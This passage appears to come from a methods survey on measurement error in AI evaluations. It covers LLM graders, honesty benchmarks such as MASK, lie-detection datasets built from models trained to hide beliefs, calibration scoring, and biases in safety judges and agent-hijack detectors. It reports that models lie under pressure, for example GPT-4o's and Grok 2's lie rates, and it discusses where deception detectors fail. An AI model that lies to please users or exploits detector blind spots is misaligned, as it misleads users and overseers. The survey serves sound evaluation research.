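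The method requires a sample with the same mix of right and wrong answers as the test. Suppose the 200 human grades came from a weaker model that matches the key 60% of the time. The grader would pass 62.2% of that model's answers, so the difference would be −2.2 points and the estimate for the stronger model would be 87.8% instead of 92%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 92%, as long as the grader is equally accurate on both models. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction for this reason. It was the only one of the five estimators they compared that stayed unbiased when they varied the accuracy of the sample.

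A grader's specificity may not be the same for every model, though. A strong model's wrong answers are often near misses, which a grader is more likely to accept, so a specificity measured on weak models will probably be too high. Regrading answers from the model under test is safer, and prediction-powered inference then works well and is often more precise.

Sometimes automatic grades don't help. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected score beats human grades alone, assuming an unlimited number of automatic grades. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 94% for a model that is right 92% of the time, while 85% is enough for a model that is right half the time. None of the seven graders they tried was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval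 benchmark.

### How accurate graders are

Graders of short factual answers do well. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same grade to 98.2% of 4,160 responses. They can't both be right about the other 1.8%, so their average error rate is at least 0.9%. It could be higher, because both could be wrong about some of the responses they agreed on.

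When Haas and colleagues graded each response to SimpleQA Verified ten times, they used a setting that makes the grader's output unusually random. Besides near misses on numbers, which the first section mentioned, three kinds of response confused the grader:

- correct answers that add information or correct an assumption in the question
- claims that the information doesn't exist or is hard to find
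- vague refusals, such as a reply that a television series never gives the exact number of years a character worked in his department, when the reference answer is 7

In the last two cases, the grader has to decide whether the model abstained or gave a wrong answer, which affects any score that treats the two differently. Haas and colleagues rewrote the instructions so that the grader counts only the part of a response that answers the question. If a response lists several candidates without settling on one, the grader marks it as not attempted. This prevents a model from earning points by naming every plausible answer.

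Repeated grading detects unstable grades, but a mistake the grader makes all ten times looks stable. The test therefore can't replace measuring the grader's sensitivity and specificity against human grades.

Long answers are much harder to grade. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four factuality tests from Google, one of which asks for long answers about pictures. People list facts for each picture and mark the essential ones. A grader checks whether a response covers the essential facts and whether it contradicts anything on the list, in the picture or in common knowledge. One otherwise correct description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's signature was in white inside the mural instead of in black below it.

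To validate the grader, people marked each essential fact as supported or not, and went through other responses sentence by sentence looking for contradictions.

| Check | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the essential facts | 64% | 83% |
| Contains no contradiction | 82% | 78% |

A grader with these rates for coverage would pass only 64% of responses even if every one were complete. Yet Gemini 3 Pro's published coverage score is 68.4%, which the Rogan-Gladen correction would turn into an impossible 109%. Either the grader was more sensitive on the test itself, or the published score isn't calculated the same way as the yes-or-no verdict that Cheng and colleagues validated. In both cases, the published rates can't be used to correct the published scores.

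### Choosing which answers people should label

Human labels are the expensive part of all these methods, and the items where the grader is least sure are not always the best ones to label. More labels reduce the grader's epistemic uncertainty but not the disagreement among experts.

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) divides total uncertainty into the annotators' expected disagreement and the part that another label would be expected to reduce. The grader predicts how a group of annotators would split on an item. A statistical model then estimates how many real labels that prediction is worth and combines it with the labels already collected.

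Lail first tried this on 500 weighted three-sided dice with known odds. GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would fall. The estimate of reducible uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with how evenly the die was balanced. The model's stated confidence was useless, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information about the die and 15 when it was detailed enough for an almost perfect prediction.

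Lail compared ways of choosing a tenth of 3,113 ChaosNLI items to receive more labels, when each item already had between zero and ten. Choosing by reducible uncertainty removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty. Choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well as choosing by reducible uncertainty (14.3 units of error removed, compared with 15.0). This is because the grader's predictions were as informative as about five labels on nearly every item, so the items with the fewest labels also had the most reducible uncertainty. Until someone tests the method on items where the grader's predictions are more informative for some than for others, choosing the items with the fewest labels seems good enough.

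Labels chosen in either way are not a random sample, so they shouldn't be used directly in the corrections above. An evaluator has to weight them to account for how likely each item was to be chosen, or keep a separate random sample for estimating the error rate.

### Easy questions and repeated attempts

A test of very easy questions should have few ambiguous items and few false reference answers, so most errors on it should be model failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, with 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four close variants.

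The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average was 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family. All five solved every family at least once, so they seem able to solve the problems, but not reliably. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

Requiring consistency also magnifies the effect of any faults in the test, because one false reference answer makes a whole family impossible for a truthful model to pass. If 2% of the prompts were faulty, each in a different family, about 8% of the 136 families would be impossible. Some faults are likely because each original prompt was selected only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. However, reviewers kept only prompts that people could easily solve.

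The best model's score limits how much such faults could explain. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). Unless some of its answers matched false reference answers, faults can account for at most about 7.6 points of any model's shortfall. The top five models fall short by 14.2 points on average, so at least about 6.6 of those points are due to the models or to inconsistent grading.

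Repeated attempts also help divide up errors on other tests. Questions that a strong model fails every time are often faulty, as in the physics audit. If the model is right on some attempts and wrong on others, the answer key is probably correct and the failures are more likely to be the model's.

### Three remedies for ambiguous questions

Once an audit has found the 15 ambiguous questions in the invented benchmark, the developer can delete them, accept several answers to each, or score the answers against soft labels. The table assumes the developer has also corrected the answer key and the grading, so the model has 941 right answers, 44 wrong ones and 15 defensible ones. For soft labels, it also assumes that annotators split 60 to 40 on each ambiguous question, that the model gave the less popular answer, and that each answer's score is the share of annotators who chose it.

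| Remedy | The model's score | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the questions | 95.5% | 100% |
| Accept every defensible answer | 95.6% | 100% |
| Score against soft labels | 94.7% | 99.4% |

Deleting flawed questions takes the least work. For the FACTS test of web search, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions for which three people agreed that the answer was correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. The test therefore covers less of what users ask, since real questions are often vague, and it doesn't measure how a model handles an unclear question.

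Accepting several answers keeps the questions in the benchmark, but someone has to list every defensible answer, and a list that is too broad accepts some wrong ones. For numbers, Haas and colleagues required an exact match for counts up to 50 and allowed about 1% either way for medium-sized quantities and about 5% for very large ones. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the reference answer is 2,111,578. The old grader rejected an answer that was off by 46 visitors. The new range accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, so a model could be off by 100,000 visitors and still be marked correct.

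Soft labels keep the most information, especially if the model gives probabilities, but they need many annotators. When Lail split the 100 votes on each ChaosNLI item in half, the two halves differed by 0.158 on average, on a scale from 0 to 2. Even a perfect prediction would therefore show some error when scored against 50 votes.

Soft labels are also unsuitable for popular misconceptions, because if 30% of annotators believe the goldfish myth, a model would get partial credit for repeating it. For factual questions with a few clear readings, accepting several answers is usually best. Evaluators should reword or delete questions with too many readings to list. Soft labels make most sense when the model should predict how opinion splits.

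### What a benchmark should publish

Readers can't repeat the calculation for a real benchmark unless its developers publish the inputs:

- the numbers of correct, wrong and abstaining answers for each model, not only a combined score
- the name, version and instructions of the grader
- the grader's sensitivity and specificity, with the number of human grades behind them and the models that wrote the answers
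- the results of an audit, including a random sample of the answers that matched the key
- an interval that covers errors by the grader and in the key, as well as the choice of questions
- a record of every change to the questions, the key and the instructions

A new version of the grader can change every score. The second version of FACTS Grounding, which tests whether long answers stick to a given document, has the same prompts as the first but different graders. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a new model, names the three models that graded that model's answers on this test.

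A small change in instructions can matter just as much. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that SimpleQA Verified was a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Models had declined to answer 15% of questions on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82%. After the change, the average fell to under 1%. Epoch AI retired its older scores because they depended partly on a model's willingness to try, whereas the new ones measure how much it can recall when pushed to guess.

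### Recent scores on SimpleQA Verified and FACTS

The best published scores come from Google DeepMind (2025), Cheng and colleagues, and The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). All predate GPT-6.2 Astra, so current models may well do better.

| Test | Best score | Model | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 72.1% | Gemini 3 Pro | December 2025 |
| FACTS, average of the four tests | 68.8% | Gemini 3 Pro | December 2025 |
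| FACTS Parametric (recall without tools) | 78.9% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 |
| FACTS Search (questions that need web search) | 85.6% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 |
| FACTS Grounding (answers based on a document) | 76.2% | GPT-5.2 | March 2026 |
| FACTS Multimodal (questions about pictures) | 46.9% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | December 2025 |

Gemini's lead on FACTS Parametric calls for some caution. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, wrote the first version of the answer key, and three people who could see its answers then checked each one. Any mistakes they missed are more likely to match the answers of other Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grades the test.

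Cheng and colleagues helpfully publish intervals, which many benchmarks omit. They give Gemini 3 Pro's score on FACTS Parametric as 76.4% plus or minus 1.8 points. That margin accounts only for the random choice of 2,104 questions, not for errors in the grading or the answer key. If the grader wrongly rejected 3% of the answers that matched the key and made no other mistakes, the corrected score would be 78.8%, above the interval's upper limit of 78.2%.

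## Separating dishonesty from error

An answer key can show that a statement is false, but not that a model lied. A factuality test can even mark a lie as correct. If a model believes that goldfish forget everything within seconds but denies it to please a biologist, it is lying even though its statement is true.

An honesty test needs each item labeled with what the model believes, rather than with the correct answer. Evaluators can't look this up, so they infer it from the model's other answers, and a wrong inference can make an honest model look dishonest.

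### TruthfulQA

Developers have often cited truthfulness tests as evidence of honesty. The best known is *TruthfulQA* (2021), which asks questions that people commonly get wrong and compares the answers with sets of true and false reference answers. As Ren and colleagues recount, larger models at first did worse on it because they repeated more misconceptions from their training text, but still larger models later did better. Both trends concern what the models had learned, so neither shows whether the models stated what they believed.

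*TruthfulQA* also reports two checks of its own labels. In one, a person chose the true answer from pairs of reference answers to 100 questions. In the other, a second person answered questions without seeing the references, and the test marked 6% of these answers as false. Based on these checks, *TruthfulQA* assumes that people would dispute 2% to 6% of its evaluations, and it warns that labelling alone could explain very small differences between models. *HalluLens* (2025) adds that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date.

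### How MASK works

Ren and colleagues built MASK to compare statements with beliefs instead. It has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public, each about a proposition that has a checkable value, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test has four steps:

1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to state something false, such as a request for a flattering press release.
2. In separate conversations, the model answers a neutral question about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no propositions, two more questions approach the fact indirectly.
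3. A second language model reads every response and records the value it commits to. A phrase like "some people say" doesn't count as a commitment.
4. A program compares the values. If the statement under pressure differs from the belief, the model has lied. If the model dodges the question, the program records an evasion, and if the neutral answers are inconsistent, it records "no belief".

The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so evasions and missing beliefs count in the model's favour. According to Scale AI, 27% of the examples skip the second step because their prompts already contain the fact.

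MASK's honesty score does not depend on the true value of the proposition. An error in the answer key can therefore distort MASK's accuracy score but not its honesty score.

The table shows results for five models from the original study. The last column gives lies as a share of the answers that were clearly honest or clearly lies.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Honesty score | Lies among clear answers |
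|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 67% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 82% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, has the best honesty score in the study, mostly because it gives answers that the test can't classify. Among the answers it could classify, about half were lies, a higher rate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

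A single run also misses occasional lies. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times, GPT-4o lied at least once on 63% of the examples.

All these models date from early 2025 or before, and later results are patchy. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised the honesty score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to as much as 81.2% by altering its internal activations during text generation. A blog post, *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, previews results for seven newer models. Most still fit the old pattern, in which models trained with more compute lie more, but two were much more honest than the pattern predicts. The post doesn't name them. It also mentions that a public implementation of MASK used a stricter belief check than the original until the error was corrected. A stricter check finds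 fewer beliefs and therefore fewer lies, which makes models look more honest.

### The floor that belief measurement creates

Suppose a model always states what it believes, but the test records its belief incorrectly on 4% of items. A test of 1,000 items will then count up to 40 honest statements as lies, with fewer if the model evades some of those questions. MASK needs no belief questions for 274 of its 1,000 public examples, so the same error rate on the other 726 would make about 29 honest statements count as lies.

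Misreading also hides real lies. On a yes-or-no proposition, a lie contradicts the true belief and so matches the misread one. If λ is the true share of lies, m is the share of beliefs misread, and the two are unrelated, then

measured share of lies = λ(1 − m) + (1 − λ)m

With m at 4%, this gives

| True share of lies | Measured share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 13.2% |
| 45% | 45.4% |

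The misreadings hardly matter for a model like GPT-4o, which lies on nearly half the items. But if a model's measured lying rate is 5%, most of its apparent lies are probably misreadings.

We don't know m for MASK. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their final verdicts agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. With so few examples, the true agreement rate could be from about 80% to 91%. The comparison also tests only whether the second language model read the responses correctly. If a model's neutral answers don't reflect its belief, the human labels will contain the same mistake as the automatic ones.

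An evaluator could measure part of the floor by asking one more neutral question and scoring the answer as if it were a response to the pressure prompt. The neutral question doesn't pressure the model to lie, so any answer scored as a lie is a measurement error. This would probably underestimate the floor, because responses to pressure prompts are longer and harder to classify.

### Repeated questions and unstable beliefs

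Asking several times removes most random misreadings. If each reading is wrong 4% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong about 0.5% of the time, which cuts the 40 false lies to about five. Keeping only the items on which all three readings agree nearly eliminates false lies, but it also discards 115 of the 1,000 items.

Neither method filters out errors that recur. If the model misunderstands the wording of 30 questions in the same way every time, the test will still misclassify these 30 errors as lies. Asking the questions in different words, as MASK does for yes-or-no propositions, should catch some of them.

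Excluding items with unstable beliefs can also bias the result. Suppose a model holds firm beliefs on 800 of 1,000 items and lies on 200 of those 800. Its beliefs on the remaining 200 items are real but weak, so its neutral answers vary. The table compares two cases.

| Lies on the 200 weak items | True share of lies | After excluding them | Counting them as not lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32% | 25% | 20% |
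| 10% | 22% | 25% | 20% |

Exclusion overstates the model's honesty if the model gives in to pressure more easily when its belief is weak, and understates it if the model tends to evade when unsure. Any error from MASK's own rule, shown in the last column, can only overstate honesty here.

The first case may be more common. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) repeatedly challenged 12 models on their beliefs in three domains. In 83% of the combinations of model and domain, the less stable beliefs moved more on average, even though the models had started out as confident in them as in the more stable ones. Some of that movement may be a sincere change of mind, though, rather than a lie.

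The choice of rule also affects MASK's main finding. When Ren and colleagues excluded the items without a belief, the link between more compute and less honesty weakened, and it disappeared in the version with ten runs. It is therefore better to publish both scores, as *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) does, along with the number of excluded items.

### Role-play and changed beliefs

Even if we interpret the model's neutral answers perfectly, we may not learn what it believes under pressure. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) make this their main criticism of MASK and similar tests in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*.

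In one MASK example, the model plays a secret service agent, and the president asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but also described its ramrod posture and racing pulse, as if it were writing fiction. MASK would score this as a lie. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anybody, any more than an actor is. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. They didn't ask directly whether a prompt was realistic because that might have made the model suspicious.

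Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement made with intent to mislead, but MASK relies on prompts in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone, rather than checking for intent. To support this approach, they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had been truthful. Its answers matched MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of cases. A model that had just finished playing a role might give the same answers, so this doesn't settle whether it intended to mislead.

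A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. After a MASK prompt, by contrast, a single request to stop role-playing almost always worked. They conclude that Gemini had probably come to believe it was Qwen, and so wasn't lying when it said so.

MASK misses some lies as well. In another example, the model worked for a church with a rodent problem, and a visitor asked whether the staff knew about it. The model said yes, then invented a pest control service and claimed the animals stayed away from the sanctuary. MASK counted this as honest because the proposition covered only whether the staff knew.

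Smith and colleagues think these problems matter less when using MASK to compare models than when using it to label individual responses. That is reasonable if the errors affect all the models about equally. But Gemma 3 27B found many more of the prompts believable than the larger Gemini models did, so two models' scores could differ partly because one more readily treats the test as fiction.

### Labels in lie-detection datasets

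A lie detector for language models is usually a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Its developers need responses labelled as lies or honest answers, and recent audits have found serious problems with those labels.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined a dataset of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. If a model answers correctly when the question is harmless but wrongly when the user mentions building a weapon, the dataset labels the second answer a lie. An automated check disputed the reference answer for 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest.

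A false reference answer doesn't always make the honesty label wrong. The model did lie if it sincerely believed the false answer and then gave a different one under pressure, but if it was only guessing, it just changed its guess. If every disputed label were wrong, a perfect detector would match only 66% of the "lie" labels and 87% of the "honest" labels, for an average of 76.5%. Cooney and colleagues say they are unsure how much the errors affect published results.

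Another kind of dataset comes from models that researchers have trained to deceive. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise, and it may simply have learned to produce that claim automatically. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of such models and, for most families, found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. One model, trained to secretly believe that its user was female, still assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

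Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of their own and kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. Three detectors that had averaged 81% to 85% on models told to lie scored between 50% and 65% on these responses, where 50% is chance. A fourth detector, which reads the written reasoning, reached 82%, but it had an advantage because the responses were selected using that same reasoning. Cooney and colleagues call this circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that some method can detect.

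*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a much lower error rate for its labels, 0.74%, based on comparing them with the verdicts of Claude Fable 5. Language models had also filtered the labels, so the comparison would miss any mistakes those models share with Fable 5.

Some labels depend on a disputed definition of lying. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) records a lie when a model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims, for example, to have a doctorate in mathematics. But an expert's opinion is evidence, so the model may have changed its mind. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts a model playing a flat-earther as lying whenever it contradicts what it says as an ordinary assistant, on the grounds that the user reads the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for stating it.

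Von Klinski and colleagues sampled five neutral answers to each question to establish the model's ordinary belief, and dropped any question the model got wrong. Cooney and colleagues applied a similar filter to their prompted lies. This makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves only true honest answers and false lies. A program that only checked facts could score perfectly on such data, so it can't be used to test whether a detector distinguishes lies from honest mistakes. That test also requires questions on which the model is sincerely wrong.

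### Whether models have stable beliefs

All these labels assume that a belief measured in one conversation still holds in another. The best evidence for this comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), which tested models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In one domain, the cases were patients who might have kidney disease. Models answered 16 prompts about each case, some asking for a probability and others asking whether to order a test or accept a bet. If a model has a coherent belief about a case, a single number should predict all 16 responses.

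For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some of the responses could be used to rank two cases correctly on the others about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less consistent. Ren and colleagues likewise found that larger models passed MASK's consistency checks more often.

By contrast, Smith and colleagues argue that models' beliefs depend far more on context than people's or animals' do. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) supports this. It reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety, and that Grok 4's shifted by 27.2% on political issues after it read texts from the opposing side. But these are mostly opinions, and beliefs about facts may be more stable. In the study of 12 models, the typical stability score was 0.88 for the locations of cities, but only 0.71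 for what drugs treat.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Smolin and Wilder varied the question but kept the facts of the case the same, and they didn't pressure the models to mislead anyone. Their result makes it reasonable to speak of a capable model's belief within one setting. But an honesty label is valid only if the belief also stays the same under the pressure prompt, and the Qwen example shows that it sometimes doesn't. The labels are probably most reliable for well-known facts, strong models and short, realistic prompts.

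### Honesty about uncertainty

A model can also be dishonest about how sure it is. The usual way to score stated probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability that a statement is true, and y is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

The score rewards honesty. If a model believes a statement with probability q but reports p, its expected score by its own lights is

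(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. A model that is 95% sure but reports 70% expects to lose an extra 0.0625.

In 1973, Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty

Calculating calibration error and resolution requires grouping the statements by the probability the model gave. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's probability and the share of its statements that are true. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of true statements and the overall share, so it measures how well the model separates true statements from false ones. Outcome uncertainty is the overall share of true statements multiplied by the overall share of false ones.

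Here are four models on 1,000 statements, 700 of which are true.

| Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every statement | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% for 750 statements (675 true), 10% for the rest | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 100% for the same 750, 0% for the rest | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 100% for the 700 true ones, 0% for the rest | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |

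The first model assigns a probability of 70% and is right 70% of the time, so it has no calibration error, yet it scores 0.21. That score comes from the outcome uncertainty term, which depends only on the mix of true and false statements in the test. Despite the term's name, the 0.21 is not an irreducible floor, since the last model shows that more knowledge can cancel it completely. It would be a floor if each outcome were a random draw from a bag in which 70% of the balls are red, because then no further knowledge could improve the prediction.

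The third model is overconfident but still scores better than the first because it has more knowledge. Assessing honesty therefore requires looking at calibration error separately. But calibration error compares a model's confidence with the truth rather than with its belief, and a model can be sincerely overconfident. A closer test of honesty would compare the model's stated probability with the one implied by its decisions, such as the bets it accepts. Smolin and Wilder found that stated probabilities track the beliefs inferred from decisions fairly well in the most capable models.

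Stated probabilities are also noisy. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), they varied with an average standard deviation of about 0.10 when the same prompt was repeated, and telling the model how its answers would be scored moved them by about 0.12. If the first model in the table had an internal probability of 70% for every statement, but its stated probabilities had the noise seen across repeated prompts, its Brier score would rise to about 0.219, with an apparent calibration error of 0.009. Averaging five reports per statement would cut that error to about 0.002.

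## How labelling errors distort safety evaluations

The previous section showed that when a model rarely lies, most of its apparent lies can be measurement errors. This problem is often worse in safety evaluations, because seriously harmful responses can be even rarer than lies. Many of these evaluations use a second language model, called the judge, to flag harmful responses. The judge also flags some harmless ones, so the evaluation has an error floor above zero, which is the harm rate it would measure for a model that never gave a harmful response.

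### Why most flags are false when harm is rare

Suppose 0.2% of a model's responses are harmful. The judge flags 90% of the harmful responses (its sensitivity) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate, or 1 minus its specificity). The table shows the expected results for 100,000 responses.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 998 | 1,178 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,802 | 98,822 |

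The judge flags 1.18% of the responses, and 85% of its flags are false. If the developer halves the true harm rate from 0.2% to 0.1%, the flagged share falls only to 1.09%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 220,000 responses from each version of the model. With a perfect judge, about 23,000 would be enough.

Harder prompts reduce the problem because more of the responses are harmful. If 10% are harmful, the same judge flags 9.9% of all responses, and only 9% of its flags are false. But the result is then a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI builds its main benchmarks for disallowed content from difficult cases, and its system card for GPT-5.6 warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

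*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows that harmful outputs too rare for most tests to detect would still occur once a model is widely deployed. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs will not violate its harassment policy, which leaves 466 violations per million. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 1,000 compliant outputs per million.

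The false-alarm rate also depends on how closely the harmless cases resemble harmful ones. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested software that detects when an outsider has taken control of an AI agent. Given one hijacked run and one that wasn't, one detector ranked the hijacked run as more suspicious 88% of the time, a good score on a common measure. But when 2% of runs were hijacked, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. It flagged 12% of ordinary runs and 39% of harmless runs that were hard to tell from hijacked ones. An evaluator who measures the false-alarm rate only on easy cases will therefore trust the flags too much.

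### Correcting a very low rate

The Rogan-Gladen correction from "Dividing a measured error rate among its causes" also works for harm rates, where it becomes

harm rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (1.178% − 1%) / 0.89 = 0.2%, as it should. The difficulty is that the answer depends on a small difference between two larger numbers, one of which comes from a limited sample.

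Suppose people check 500 harmless responses to measure the judge's false-alarm rate. On average, the judge will have flagged five of them. If it flagged six, the measured rate is 1.2% and the corrected harm rate is −0.02%. The judge will flag six or more about 38% of the time.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to detect recommendations of items missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

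Reporting a negative estimate as zero would make the model look safer than the evidence allows. With six false alarms in 500, the true false-alarm rate could be as low as 0.44%, so the harm rate could be as high as about 0.8%.

An evaluator would need about 12,000 human-checked harmless responses to measure the harm rate to within 0.2 percentage points, even with an unlimited number of automatic verdicts. That is barely enough to tell a rate of 0.2% from zero. Measuring it to within 0.1 points would take about 48,000 checked responses, or about 4,700 if the judge's false-alarm rate were 0.1% instead of 1%.

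Having people read the flagged responses usually takes less work. In the example, they would read 1,178 responses and find about 180 harmful ones. Dividing 180 by the sensitivity of 90% gives 200 harmful responses in 100,000, or 0.2%. If the evaluator measured the sensitivity on 100 known harmful responses, the 95% interval would run from about 0.17% to 0.23%. The false-alarm rate no longer affects the estimate. The sensitivity is now the weak point, because the known harmful responses may be easier to recognise than the ones this model produces.

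### Random and systematic noise

Label noise is random, for the purpose of comparing two models, if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both. In that case, on average,

measured difference = true difference × (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

The judge in the example would shrink a true difference of 0.1 percentage points to 0.089. The false alarms also add variation that can hide the difference in a small test, but the safer model still has the lower flagged rate on average.

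Systematic labelling errors can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A gives harmful responses 0.1% of the time and model B 0.2%. Model A explains its refusals in detail, and the judge misclassifies some of these explanations as harmful, so the judge's false-alarm rate is 1.2% for A and 1% for B. The judge will flag 1.29% of A's responses and 1.18% of B's. Collecting more responses would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

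*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) measured both random and systematic errors in LLM judges' safety verdicts. Eleven judges chose the safer of two responses across 2,303 pairs. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the same pairs again, 5.7% of its verdicts changed, but the changes mostly cancelled out and moved the models' win rates by only 0.5%. Adding only an apology to the start of one model's responses moved the win rate by 15%. In a separate test, the judges compared each response with a copy that began with an apology. Nine of the 11 clearly favoured the copy with the apology, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time.

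The order of the two responses also mattered, by up to 29% for Claude 3 Haiku. An evaluator can cancel this bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders, but the effect of apologies has no equally simple fix. A panel of three judges with opposing biases reduced that effect but did not remove it. All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier.

Real responses often contain something like the added apology. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government AI safety institutes and partner bodies tested two models in ten languages. The most common reason the judge and human annotators disagreed was that a response opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. In one example, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked about running a DNA test on it. The model explained what the test would require and recommended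 getting legal advice. The judge accepted the response because it was factual and contained a warning, but the annotator rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to endorse the plan.

Writing style can also distort a judge's safety labels. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses in different styles, and people confirmed that almost none of the safety labels should change. When the responses read like stories, the HarmBench judge missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%, and the WildGuard judge missed 12%, up from 2%. Only 50 of the responses were harmful, so WildGuard's increase amounts to five responses. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful stories but flagged more harmless ones. A model with a narrative style could therefore look safer or more dangerous, depending on the judge.

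Judges may also favour models from their own developer. *X-AgentRed* (2026) tests whether AI agents cause harm while handling harmless requests and reports separate results from two judges.

| Model tested | Harmful, according to Claude Opus 5 | Harmful, according to GPT-5.6 | Both judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 52.8% | 39.6% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.0% | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 28.8% | 22.4% | 18.0% |
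| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.4% | 19.6% | 7.6% |

Both judges rank the four models in the same order, but the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 is about 30 points under one judge and 4 under the other. GPT-5.6 is the more lenient judge on every model except Anthropic's, and most lenient on OpenAI's. This suggests favouritism by at least one judge, but we can't tell which without human labels. The judges flagged Claude Opus 4.8 at similar overall rates, but mostly in different cases.

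Measuring a judge's accuracy and correcting for its errors separately for each model requires many labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did this for two versions of a prompt. The difference between them was 11.3 percentage points according to the automatic scorer and 7.0 according to the study's main rater. Correcting each version separately gave a difference of 3.2 points, but the paper treats this estimate as too imprecise to report as a main result because only 48 answers per version were checked.

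### How often safety judges match people

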